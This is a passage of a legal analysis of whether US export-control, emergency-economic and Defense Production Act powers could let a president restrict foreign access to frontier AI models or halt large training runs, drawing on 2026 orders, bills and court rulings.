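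This is probably the government's best argument, but it covers only some of the model's answers. Lutnick put the whole model under export controls and named no dangerous category of output. To justify a total ban this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, and that depends on how serious the jailbreak was. Harvard Law Review adds that a future answer is only something a user might get, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

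3. **Access gives an adversary what matters.** A hacker with an account can use the model's skills without ever seeing its weights. As a policy argument this is persuasive. But someone who rents a controlled chip over the internet also gets most of its value, and BIS has read its powers as not covering that rental.

A court could uphold a narrower order more easily. The government's case is strongest for restricting access to model weights, because an employee who opens the file has the model itself. It is weaker for outputs that contain controlled technical data, and weakest for a ban on all remote use by foreigners. That ban was the part of the June order that made Anthropic shut the models down, and one customer with employees in Canada sued over it on 23 June.

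### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give Commerce clear power over remote access by adding the term to ECRA alongside exports.

The bill's supporters argued that current law leaves a gap. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said more cautiously that existing laws do not "explicitly" cover it. The two senators who introduced a companion bill also used the word "explicitly" in the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

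Opponents of the June order can argue that Congress would not need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The argument has some force, especially since the BIS opinions support it, but courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an earlier law. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power. The speakers were also mostly concerned about Chinese companies renting American chips, not foreigners chatting with a model. The vote would probably matter more in a challenge to an order covering the whole industry, because judges would then be more likely to apply the major questions doctrine.

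The two chambers' versions would affect AI models very differently. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access by any foreign person, over any network connection, to any item under ECRA that is in a different location from that person. Commerce must also find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A French engineer in Boston using a model in a Virginia data centre seems to qualify. IAPS also reads this version as covering finished software services, which would give BIS clear authority over access to models.

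The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only users who are linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are outside the United States and are using rented computing infrastructure. A chatbot does not count as such infrastructure. The bill's powers would expire after ten years. Even if it had been law in June, Lutnick could not have used it to issue an order against every foreign user of Fable.

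The House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. The Lobby lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee, with no Senate vote. In June a coalition backed by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. If it is left out, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so anyone drafting an order would need to check the defence bill's final text.

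In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent on 3 August, five senators asked the administration which powers it would use for future restrictions and whether it would again apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States. They argued that a proper system for evaluating leading models needs a statute.

### Penalties

Under ECRA, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil penalties do not require intent. The statute caps them at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In January 2025, Commerce raised the $300,000 figure to $374,474 to adjust for inflation. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

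These amounts are small compared with a large AI developer's revenue, but they can multiply. If BIS counted each foreign user as a separate violation, a company with 10,000 foreign users could face about $3.7 billion in civil penalties. A court might reject that way of counting, but few executives would want to test it while also risking prison. This helps explain why a company might obey a letter that its lawyers think is invalid.

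### What export controls could do for the sample order

Export controls would work best for the foreign-access version of a halt, which would keep new models trained with more than 10^26 operations from foreigners. The president could direct the Commerce Department to carry it out under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI system to control. BIS could add them to the control list and require a licence before a developer sent them abroad or let foreign staff open them. It could start from the text of the Biden rule, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown suggests instead using 0Y521, a temporary category for items BIS has not yet classified. Under either approach, every developer would know in advance which models were covered, and BIS would not have to stretch a rule about military intelligence to cover civilians such as Canadian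 accountants.

Publication is harder to stop, because a developer that planned to post its weights publicly would cite the exemption for published material. BIS wrote that exemption and could narrow it for models above the threshold, but the change would raise free speech objections.

A ban on foreign customers using a model remotely would meet the same objections as the June letter. BIS could amend its regulations to define "release" as including remote use, which would at least give companies a public rule. But the definition could not go beyond what ECRA allows, and the department would have to explain why it was abandoning its advisory opinions. The instruction to cloud providers to refuse training for foreign customers has the same problem, because a provider can rent out its machines without exporting them. The government would have a better case for restricting customers with ties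 to Chinese or Russian military intelligence than for restricting a German car maker.

The domestic version has almost no support in export law, because no item leaves the country and no foreign person receives technology. The phrase "in-country transfer", which appears throughout ECRA and in Lutnick's letters, means a change of user or purpose within one foreign country, so it does not provide that support. Axios called it a "domestic transfer" in its first report, which could lead readers to think it covers transfers within the United States.

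ECRA contains one power over what Americans themselves do, wherever they are. It covers activities relating to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, certain weapons-related plants and foreign nuclear projects at sea, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress required a link to specific weapons or services, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The government might argue that training a model able to design a pathogen relates to biological weapons, but a court would have to read the list very loosely to find a power over all large training runs, and the major questions doctrine weighs against that reading.

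A president might still be able to restrict AI companies more in practice than the statute authorizes. The Commerce Department could send every leading developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and any company unable to identify foreign users would have to withdraw its new model or risk penalties. If it withdrew the model, Americans would temporarily lose access too.

That pressure would weaken as companies learned to screen their users. Developers could ask individuals for proof of citizenship or residency and require business customers to certify who would have access. Lutnick's second letter already used a form of screening, a list of approved organisations. Companies that saw Anthropic's shutdown would have good reason to prepare such checks, so a second round of letters might not keep a model from American businesses for close to 90 days.

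Export controls would disrupt training less. A ban on foreign staff handling weights could remove many of a laboratory's researchers, including, as Rozenshtein warns, some of the people needed to fix a dangerous flaw. This might make a large training run considerably slower and more expensive, but the company could continue it with citizens and green-card holders, who could also use the finished model internally. Export controls give the president no evident power to order an American company to stop a training run.

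## Emergency economic powers and the need for a foreign link

Unlike export law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Bullock and colleagues cite a count in which it was the only or main statute behind 65 of 71 national emergencies. Its language is broad enough to let a president forbid almost any business dealing, but only if a foreigner has an interest in the property involved. An American company training a model in Texas may own no such property.

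### What IEEPA allows

Under U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), as amended since, a president has to satisfy five conditions:

1. An "unusual and extraordinary threat" endangers the country's security, economy or foreign policy.
2. The threat comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country.
3. The president declares a national emergency about that threat and uses the powers only to deal with it. A new threat needs a new declaration.
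4. The order does something on Congress's list of nine verbs. The president may investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit.
5. The order applies to dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it.

Judges would probably accept a president's account of the threat. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020) explains that courts have generally deferred, within limits, to very broad uses of IEEPA against a declared threat. A president could cite Chinese attempts to steal model weights, or foreign hackers using American models to attack the electricity grid. But if the fear is that an American laboratory will lose control of its own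 system, the threat is domestic, and officials would struggle to present it as foreign.

The foreign-interest condition is separate and harder to meet. Even when there are excellent reasons to fear a foreign threat, IEEPA gives the president no power over property that belongs only to Americans.

The president can also demand records and sworn reports about dealings that involve a foreign interest. Companies that obey an order in good faith are protected from lawsuits over their compliance, so a cloud provider ordered to cancel a foreign customer's training contract would not owe damages. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and immediately send it a report naming any foreign countries the action concerns. If the order halted purely domestic training, it would be hard to identify a foreign country to name.

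### From the bank holiday to IEEPA

Congress made IEEPA narrower than the law it replaced, the Trading with the Enemy Act, because it thought presidents had used that act too broadly. Congress had passed the older act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange, gold exports and some transfers of credit, but not credit for transactions carried out wholly within the United States.

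On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt used section 5(b) to close every bank in the country. Most states had already closed or restricted their banks, and frightened depositors were withdrawing gold and cash from the others. The legal basis was weak because the country was at peace and ordinary domestic banks had no connection to an enemy. Congress fixed this on 9 March with the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what Roosevelt had done, extended section 5(b) to any national emergency a president declared, and removed the exclusion for domestic transactions. Sound banks began to reopen on 13 March.

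Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday is probably the closest a president has come to halting a whole domestic industry with emergency economic powers, but it would be a risky model for an AI halt. Roosevelt had a cooperative Congress, and many bankers wanted the closure because it stopped the withdrawals. AI developers would mostly lose money and time to their competitors. If Congress did not ratify a halt within days, the president would have to defend it in court under the existing statute.

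Later presidents used the enlarged section 5(b) for purposes far from its wartime origins. A 1977 House report, which the Supreme Court quoted in its tariff ruling, criticized them for turning it into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917".

That year Congress confined section 5(b) to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. IEEPA left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions, which a president would need to halt American AI training. It also left out the powers to take ownership of foreign property, control gold and silver bullion, and seize records. In 2001 Congress restored the power to confiscate property, but only from foreigners who had taken part in an attack or armed hostilities against the United States.

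The older powers still apply in a declared war, but Congress last declared war in 1942. Even in a declared war, the clause on property requires a foreign interest, just as IEEPA does. The clause on banking is broader because it covers payments through banks generally, not only those in which a foreigner has an interest, as under IEEPA. A president could then try to stop an American developer from paying its American cloud provider. Stopping those payments would soon interrupt training on rented chips, but not on chips the developer owns.

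### The 2026 tariff ruling

Trump tested the limits of IEEPA in 2025 by using it to impose tariffs, which no president had done before. He declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over trade deficits. He put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese ones, then at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

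On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" the "importation" of property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating something does not ordinarily include taxing it, and that when Congress gives the president tariff powers, it mentions duties and sets limits. None of the other verbs in IEEPA's list of powers lets a president raise money. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

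The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to get there. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the split:

| Opinion | Joined by | View of IEEPA | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Gorsuch, Barrett | No tariffs | Applies, and Congress gave no clear authorisation |
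| Kagan | Sotomayor, Jackson | No tariffs | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh | Thomas, Alito | Allows tariffs | Does not apply, because the authorisation is clear |

Kavanaugh also argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. Jackson wrote separately that IEEPA's committee reports show Congress intended to let presidents freeze and control foreign property.

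If the justices kept to these positions, a government lawyer would much rather defend the foreign-access version of the sample order. Kavanaugh's group would probably be sympathetic, and the lawyer would need two more votes. Kagan's group might supply them, because its members had read broad statutes generously in the vaccine and student loan cases, as Gorsuch complained in a separate opinion.

A purely domestic order to halt AI development would probably not persuade any of the three groups of justices, and the Court could reject it unanimously. Kavanaugh's argument about foreign affairs would not support it, and Kagan's group would rely on the statute's text, which requires a foreign interest.

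The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine understand it differently. Del Terzo (2026) suggests in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that these differences may decide how far the ruling extends beyond trade. Gorsuch would ask whether the president has any independent constitutional power over a subject the statute does not cover. Barrett would read the statute's words, history and context together, which makes her vote harder to predict. Under Gorsuch's test, a president might have some independent power over technology with clear military uses, but very little over a domestic commercial training run.

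### Looking for a foreign interest

A ban is a much more natural use of IEEPA than a tariff. The statute's verbs include "prevent" and "prohibit," which ordinarily mean to ban, and a ban raises no money. In the tariff case, the government had to argue that a power to prohibit imports includes a milder power to tax them, and the Court replied that taxes are different in kind. A president who forbade a sale to a foreign buyer would not need that argument. Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the verbs allow.

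But he described those verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". They all apply only to property with a foreign interest, so even a clear power to prohibit dealings does not cover purely domestic property.

Government lawyers would probably start with foreign shareholders. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a major investor in OpenAI, and foreigners own shares in Google and Meta. The law covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and courts have read that phrase broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity held legal title to the money, but the judges gave more weight to the people abroad who would benefit from it.

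A foreign minority shareholder is in a different position because the company, not the shareholder, owns the computers and models. The Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked when sanctioned people own at least half of it, which suggests that a single foreign share is not enough to give the president control. If it were, IEEPA would cover nearly every listed company in America, and Congress's decision in 1977 to leave out domestic business would have had very little effect.

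Partial foreign ownership of a data centre is a better link. SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, agreed in 2025 to help fund OpenAI's Stargate data centres. If a foreign investor owns part of a building or its chips, the president can cite the word "use" in the statute and forbid anyone to use that property for a training run above 10^26 operations. This is probably the strongest argument for stopping training under IEEPA. The developer could move the run to another site or buy out the investor, though neither is quick. Its lawyers would also argue that the government was using a minor foreign stake as a pretext for regulating American research.

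Foreign customers have an interest in their own contracts and payments. A president could forbid a developer from selling them access, but the ban would not cover its sales to Americans or the training that came before.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's leading processors in Taiwan, so the president could stop new shipments at the border. The foreign link is weaker for chips that American buyers have already paid for, because the manufacturer normally keeps no interest in them. If IEEPA covered everything that had once belonged to a foreigner, including most of the phones and cars in the country, it would have almost no limits.

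Theft of model weights would be good evidence of a foreign threat. If Chinese spies copied a model, the president could freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal in the stolen copy. But the theft would not make the spies part-owners of the original, so it would not bring the developer's next training run under IEEPA.

### The exemption for information

Even with a foreign link, IEEPA does not let the president regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it widened the wording to cover any format or medium and added CD-ROMs to its examples. A separate exemption, in the law since 1977, protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

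These provisions defeated Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020 he ordered the Commerce Department to prohibit dealings with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The department announced five bans that would have removed TikTok from app stores and then cut off the hosting and network services it needed. On 27 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app store ban hours before it was due to take effect (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, 2020).

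The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. Two judges rejected this, for different reasons. Judge Wendy Beetlestone of Pennsylvania reasoned that the bans regulated information indirectly, because they would stop Americans from exchanging videos and other material on the app (ASIL Insights, 2021). She blocked all five bans on 30 October.

Judge Carl Nichols of Washington did the same on 7 December, in his second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), but he looked at the government's purpose. He thought an order could burden information incidentally without regulating it. To decide which this order did, he read the documents officials had relied on. These listed two goals, keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of America, and both involved controlling what people sent over the app.

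Nichols contrasted this with *Walsh v. Brady*, an earlier case about a businessman who wanted to visit Cuba to buy political posters. The government had restricted travel to deprive Cuba of money, so the court let the restriction stand even though it made importing posters harder.

The order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, failed on other grounds. WeChat users argued that Trump had exceeded his powers under IEEPA, but Judge Laurel Beeler of California instead found "serious questions" under the First Amendment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020). Joe Biden withdrew both orders in 2021 before any appeals court had ruled on them, so judges elsewhere could still read the exemption more narrowly. Congress later passed a separate statute against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025.

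An AI order would raise the question of whether the exemption covers sending model weights abroad, which Bullock and colleagues considered unclear. Weights are a file of numbers, and Congress protected information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". But people can't read weights as they would a book, and most of Congress's examples are things people read, watch or listen to. A court could reasonably rule either way.

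The exemption does not protect some exports that are "otherwise controlled" under a 1979 export law. That law lapsed in 2001, and Congress replaced it with ECRA in 2018. The government would argue that putting weights on the current control list also removes the exemption's protection, although IEEPA's text still refers to the old law.

A model's answers are easier to classify, because most are text, images or computer code. Under Beetlestone's approach, a ban on all foreign use would probably fail, since it would stop an enormous exchange of information. Under Nichols's approach, the result would depend on what the president was trying to prevent. If officials wrote that they wanted to keep foreigners from learning how to make a pathogen, the order would be aimed at information. An order against foreigners using AI agents to break into computers would have a better chance of surviving, because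 officials could say they were trying to stop the break-ins. They would have to record that aim when they made the decision, since Nichols gave little weight to the narrower goal that government lawyers emphasised in court.

The Treasury's interpretation would help the government further. Its rules exempt informational materials only if they are "fully created and in existence" when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot subscriber pays for answers that don't exist yet. Nichols thought this reading went too far, however, because it would let a president control information indirectly by regulating the services that produce it.

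The exemption for personal communications would be less useful to a developer. Nichols applied it to TikTok because most users did not pay each other for their messages and videos. A conversation with a model may not count as personal communication at all, and even if it does, a paying customer of an AI company is buying answers from the other party.

### Foreign technology and cloud customers

Trump's TikTok order relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019, in Executive Order 13873. The 2019 order lets the Commerce Department stop Americans from acquiring or using communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used rules made under that order to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

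The same approach could keep DeepSeek's models, or a Chinese company's cloud service, out of American businesses. It would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic, whose technology is American. A president also could not use the 2019 emergency to halt AI development generally, because IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat.

Presidents have also used IEEPA to learn who rents American computing power. On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered checks on foreign cloud customers to combat cybercrime. Biden's 2023 AI order built on this, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any deal that could let a foreigner train a powerful model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

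In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the newer of the two orders behind the proposal, but the older one, his own from 2021, did not depend on it. Bullock and colleagues noticed that the proposal attracted much less criticism than Biden's reporting requirements for American developers. They thought this was partly because presidents have more authority over foreigners. A cloud contract with a foreign customer is also a simple case of property in which a foreigner has an interest.

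Such checks would give officials much of the information they need to enforce a ban on training for foreigners. They would be less useful for a domestic halt because they would not cover an American developer renting from an American provider.

### The sample order under IEEPA

IEEPA is most useful for the part of the foreign-access version that requires cloud providers to refuse foreign customers' training runs above 10^26 operations. Export law is hard to apply here because the provider may not export anything, but IEEPA lets the president prohibit the transaction itself. The information exemption is also less likely to cover renting out processors than running a social network, although a customer might argue that the finished model is information it has a right to receive.

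The statute's verbs would also cover a ban on selling foreigners access to new American models, and there is some precedent for using it this way. Del Terzo points out that presidents ran the export control system through IEEPA for 17 years after the 1979 export law lapsed. An order restricting foreign sales would therefore look less novel than Trump's tariffs did. Its main problem would be the exemption for information, especially if the order covered ordinary uses such as translation or homework. An order limited to autonomous hacking tools would be legally safer, but it would leave most foreign access in place.

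The ban would be hard to apply to foreigners inside the United States. A French engineer in Boston who uses a model has an interest in the subscription, but if the servers are in Virginia, the information may never cross a border, so the import and export exemption might not protect that use. If the engineer instead works for the developer and opens the weights as part of the job, the problem is different, because employees do not normally own any part of their employer's files. The deemed export rule would be a better basis for restricting that access.

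A company that broke a valid order could face penalties close to those under ECRA. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that enforces most sanctions, set the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep their 2025 penalty amounts because a government shutdown had left them without the inflation data needed to update them.

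For large training contracts, the doubling rule matters more than the fixed amount. A provider that sold a foreign customer $200 million of forbidden computing could owe $400 million. Wilful violations carry the same criminal penalties as under ECRA, including possible prison time. The government has ten years to bring a case, so a company that ignored a 90-day order could still face prosecution under a later president.

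If a president issued the full sample order under IEEPA, officials could enforce it against foreign customers and perhaps at data centres with foreign co-owners. But a developer using its own chips, or renting from a wholly American provider, would have a strong case for continuing to train. The order could thus favour companies with fewer foreign partners, even if their models were just as dangerous.

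A halt to purely domestic AI development by definition involves no foreign owner, customer or investor, so it does not meet the foreign-interest condition. Declaring a more serious emergency would not change that.

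## Using the Defense Production Act to restrict production

The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not require a foreign interest, so a president could try to use it against a wholly American company training a model in Texas. Congress passed it in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Title I contains the powers to compel companies, and Title VII adds supporting powers, such as collecting information. However, presidents have nearly always used the Act to increase production rather than restrict it.

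### Whether the Act is still in force

As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and its recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed after 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November in a funding law that moved its expiry to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

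This year Congress acted before the deadline. The stopgap bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) replaced the September date with 11 December and left the rest of the Act unchanged. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September.

The general power to direct industry would end at the deadline. Some provisions would remain, including the protection for companies that comply with DPA orders, the section on voluntary agreements between competitors, and a separate power over energy supplies. If a president signed a 90-day halt on 5 December, it would lose its legal basis within a week unless Congress renewed the Act. This gives Congress more control than it has over a national emergency, because a president can veto a resolution ending an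 emergency but cannot use a veto to extend an expiring statute.

### What Title I lets a president order

The compulsory powers are in section 101, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code. Officials routinely use the priority power to put a rating on a government order, which the supplier must then fill before its other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that this would put the Pentagon first in line for Anthropic's model Claude. Section 101 also lets the president require a company that can fill such an order to accept it. The section excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use a priority order to make researchers work for it.

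The allocation power is broader and more useful for a halt. Under section 101, the president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he considers this necessary or appropriate for the national defence.

The Act defines materials, services and facilities broadly. Chips are materials and data centres are facilities. According to the U.S. Code, services include any effort needed to develop or use a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical. Computing time rented from Amazon would probably count as a service. Congress added services to the allocation power only in 1991.

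"National defense" covers military and energy production, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, and Congress added homeland security in 2009. Preventing a new model from being used to attack the electricity grid would arguably qualify. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries.

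Subsection (b) sets the main limit. A president may not use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the normal civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

These findings can be brief. In March 2020, Trump made them in one sentence for all the health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19, and he let the health secretary add more items.

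The findings that subsection (b) requires would be harder to make honestly for AI chips. Chips may be scarce and the armed forces may want them, but a halt is meant to stop training, not to supply the armed forces. A president might try to avoid the findings by allocating computing time and data centres instead of chips, because subsection (b) mentions only materials. It is uncertain whether this would work, because developers would answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that renting time on a chip is one of those services.

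### How a halt might be built

The Commerce Department already has allocation rules in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Companies must accept allocation orders, which take several forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for defence orders. An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use. A directive can require a company to stop producing an item, or to stop using certain materials, services or facilities.

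A president could combine an allotment with a directive. For 90 days, the allotment could cap the computation available for any one model at 10^26 operations, counting earlier training, and the directive could forbid operators to exceed that cap. Operators could still use their machines to serve customers, train smaller models or do work the government had approved, such as searching hospital and power company software for flaws.

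The rule on directives is good evidence that the executive branch considers stopping production a form of allocation. But the same regulations let the department allocate only when priority orders cannot meet the defence need, or when relying on them would threaten severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. A halt does not obviously meet either condition. The department could amend these conditions, and should do so before ordering a halt, because an agency that ignores its own regulations gives challengers an easy argument.

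The government could instead buy so much computing time that too little was left for any developer to do a large training run. Cloud providers would find it hard to refuse. A company may normally reject a rated order for a service it does not supply, but cloud providers already rent out computing time.

The cost would be enormous. Suppose the government paid $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

- Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so each chip would cost $4,320.
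- One million chips would cost about $4.3 billion.
- The five largest developers had at least 3 million between them at the end of 2025, which would cost about $13 billion.

The government would have to buy nearly all the computing time, since a developer could pass 10^26 operations within 90 days with about 32,000 available chips. Congress has not provided money for this. The stopgap law also bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start new programmes, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. Commerce's rules forbid officials to use rated orders to get more than they need, so buying computing time simply to keep it from developers would violate those rules.

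### Whether a law about production can restrict it

Developers would argue that Congress wrote the DPA to increase supply, and recent practice supports them. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, 2026). During the pandemic, Trump and Biden used it to direct medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to Americans. The Act's opening findings mostly concern whether American industry can supply what the country needs for its defence (U.S. Code, 2023).

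But those findings also list "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use" among the things national defence may require. Diverting a scarce material leaves less for other users. During the Korean War, the government rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, which restricted what civilian manufacturers could make. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) observes that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

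Congress has also written specific limits into the Act. According to the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* and the sections after it, the president needs approval from Congress to control wages or prices, or to ration gasoline among types of user. In 2009 Congress repealed Title II, one of the statutes Truman chose not to use in the steel dispute. Title II had let presidents take over property, so a president can no longer use the DPA to seize a data centre. Government lawyers could point out that none of these limits forbids restricting an industry's output. That helps their case a little, although Congress did not have AI in mind when it wrote the limits.

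The Act's wording best supports an order that moves something scarce to a defence use, because the findings specify diversion to "national defense purposes". It is much harder to say what an order allocates if the president only wants to stop anyone from training a larger model. A drafter should therefore identify defence work that needs the computing time and make sure it gets done. If the chips sit idle or are used again to answer customers' questions, developers will say the allocation was a pretext.

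Courts have had little chance to settle whether the Act's allocation power can be used to restrict production, because officials have barely used that power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who thinks the power's wording is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Judges who rely on the major questions doctrine would probably be suspicious of using such an old power in a new way. The government would answer that Congress plainly authorised presidents to give companies orders under the Act, even if it is unclear how far those orders can go.

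### The gold mines of 1942

The government once used a very similar power to close most of a lawful industry, gold mining. In 1942 the armed forces needed far more copper than American mines were producing. The War Production Board, which managed the wartime economy, had already given copper and other essential mines priority for machinery, but they still lacked skilled miners. Gold mines employed such miners and used the same equipment, and the country had no urgent need for more gold.

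On 8 October 1942 the board issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to end nearly all other operations. Owners could still do the work needed to keep the mines safe and maintain their buildings and machinery, and the order exempted very small mines. The board controlled materials and equipment rather than workers, so it barred the mines from using equipment to dig and hoped the miners would move to copper mines. The order stayed in force until mid-1945.

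The owners lost almost three years of production. Congress passed a special act in 1952 that let them bring late claims in the Court of Claims, which ruled that the government owed several of them compensation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote that the government had temporarily stopped the owners from using scarce equipment and labour in wartime, and that the Constitution did not require payment for this. He wrote that the government had not occupied the mines, used them or wanted their gold. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought a complete shutdown amounted to a temporary taking of the mines.

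L-208 is a closer precedent for an AI halt than the steel seizure because the government ordered private companies to stop doing something lawful and did not want the product for itself. Someone drafting an AI halt could borrow much of the order's design, including its exemption for small operators and its permission for safety work. But the court case over L-208 was mainly about compensation, so it is weaker evidence of what a president has the power to order.

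The board also acted under a different statute, the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate materials and facilities when defence needs would cause a shortage. Much of the DPA's allocation clause repeats that act's wording. The DPA is broader in some ways, since it covers services and its basic clause does not mention a shortage. But it also contains a limit that the wartime act lacked, subsection (b), which Congress added in 1952 and rewrote in 1953. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 1953 change was meant generally to end the use of these powers over the civilian market, except in special cases of shortage.

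The country was fighting a declared war in 1942, and Burton relied heavily on that when he rejected the owners' claims. The board could also explain that it closed the gold mines because it needed the miners and machinery to produce copper. A president who halted AI training would have to find an equally concrete use for the chips, or persuade a court that preventing the training is itself a defence use.

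### The reporting duty of 2023

The government has tried twice to use the DPA on AI developers, but neither attempt was meant to stop their work. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used Title VII to make developers report on their most powerful models. It also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total power.

The order set temporary thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own:

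- Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- Clusters in one data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. An H100 can do roughly 10^15, so this meant about 100,000 of them.

In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked Biden's order before the department had adopted a final rule.

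Section 705, the power Biden appears to have used, lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when this is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Critics could object that Biden collected information about AI without using the DPA to do anything else about AI. Collecting information to enforce a Title I halt would be easier to justify, because it would show whether companies were obeying a DPA order. Inspectors could compare a developer's training logs with the cloud provider's records. However, section 705 cannot make an order lawful if Title I does not authorise it.

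### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company refused. It refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk.

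Rozenshtein thinks the legality of such an order would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If Hegseth wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, government lawyers could argue that he was only changing the terms of an existing service. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

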